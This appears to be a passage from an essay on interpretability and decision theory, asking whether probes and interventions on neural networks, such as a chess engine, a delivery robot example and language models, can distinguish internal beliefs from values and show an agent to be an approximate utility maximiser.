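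We could test a claim about values in the same way. Suppose a probe could read a language model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. If we then raised the internal value of saving pandas, the model should choose pandas more often in pairwise questions. It should also work harder on tasks that would save pandas, which the models in the writing experiment did not do for outcomes they ranked highly. If only the model's answers changed, we would have found something that controls its stated preferences, but not a utility function that guides its choices in general.

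Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. To show that an agent has a world model, researchers often check that its behaviour adapts sensibly when they alter the supposed model. But assuming that it will adapt is close to assuming that it has a model of cause and effect. This objection seems right if researchers assume the adaptation, but it is less worrying if they observe it in an experiment that could have turned out otherwise.

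An intervention can show that a quantity inside a network affects behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether that quantity represents a belief or a value. Suppose a delivery robot's network has an internal number, −5, that counts against the short route because the robot might crash there. This could represent a 0.1 probability of a crash worth −50, or a 0.5 probability of a crash worth −10. If we change the number to −2, the robot will take the short route more often, but we can't tell whether it now treats a crash as less likely or as less bad.

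The chess experiment has the same ambiguity. Sandmann and colleagues call what they altered both a "prior" for safe play, which sounds like a belief, and a "preference", which sounds like a value.

We can sometimes tell whether the number represents a belief or a value by checking what else changes it. The robot's belief should change with news about icy roads, and its value should change with how fragile the parcel is. If the number changes with both, the network may store only the product of a probability and a utility. It could then choose exactly as a maximiser would without having separate beliefs and values. A strict version of the structural criterion would exclude this robot and a looser one would include it, and we can't decide which version to use by examining the robot's internals.

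### Reading beliefs from activity

Researchers also have to decide how complex a probe they may use to find a representation. In the grid experiment, a simple linear probe identified 39% of the squares in 11-by-11 grids, while a more complex probe identified 76% from the same activity. A powerful enough probe might compute the map itself from whatever data it was given. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a world model is in the agent, the probe, or both. Comparisons with untrained networks and with probes that see only the network's input help rule out the worst cases, but there is no obvious point at which a probe becomes too complex.

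*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including models that predict how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. A network could contain a world model in one of these senses but not in another, so the term alone doesn't determine what to look for.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may depend partly on things outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If we found the part of its brain that responds to yellow things, we would have to know what it usually finds in its environment before we could call this a desire for cheese. In a world where the yellow things were flowers, the mouse's internal workings could be the same, but its goal would be different. We may therefore be unable to tell what an agent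 values by examining only the agent. This needn't affect how close the mouse is to being a maximiser, because it could compare its options equally well in either world.

Finally, even if we all agreed which parts of Leela's network correspond to beliefs and values, its moves would still follow its look-ahead in some positions and not in others. Someone predicting its play in quiet positions and someone looking for winning sacrifices that it will miss could agree about every mechanism in the network and still disagree about whether its moves follow its look-ahead closely enough to call it approximately a maximiser.
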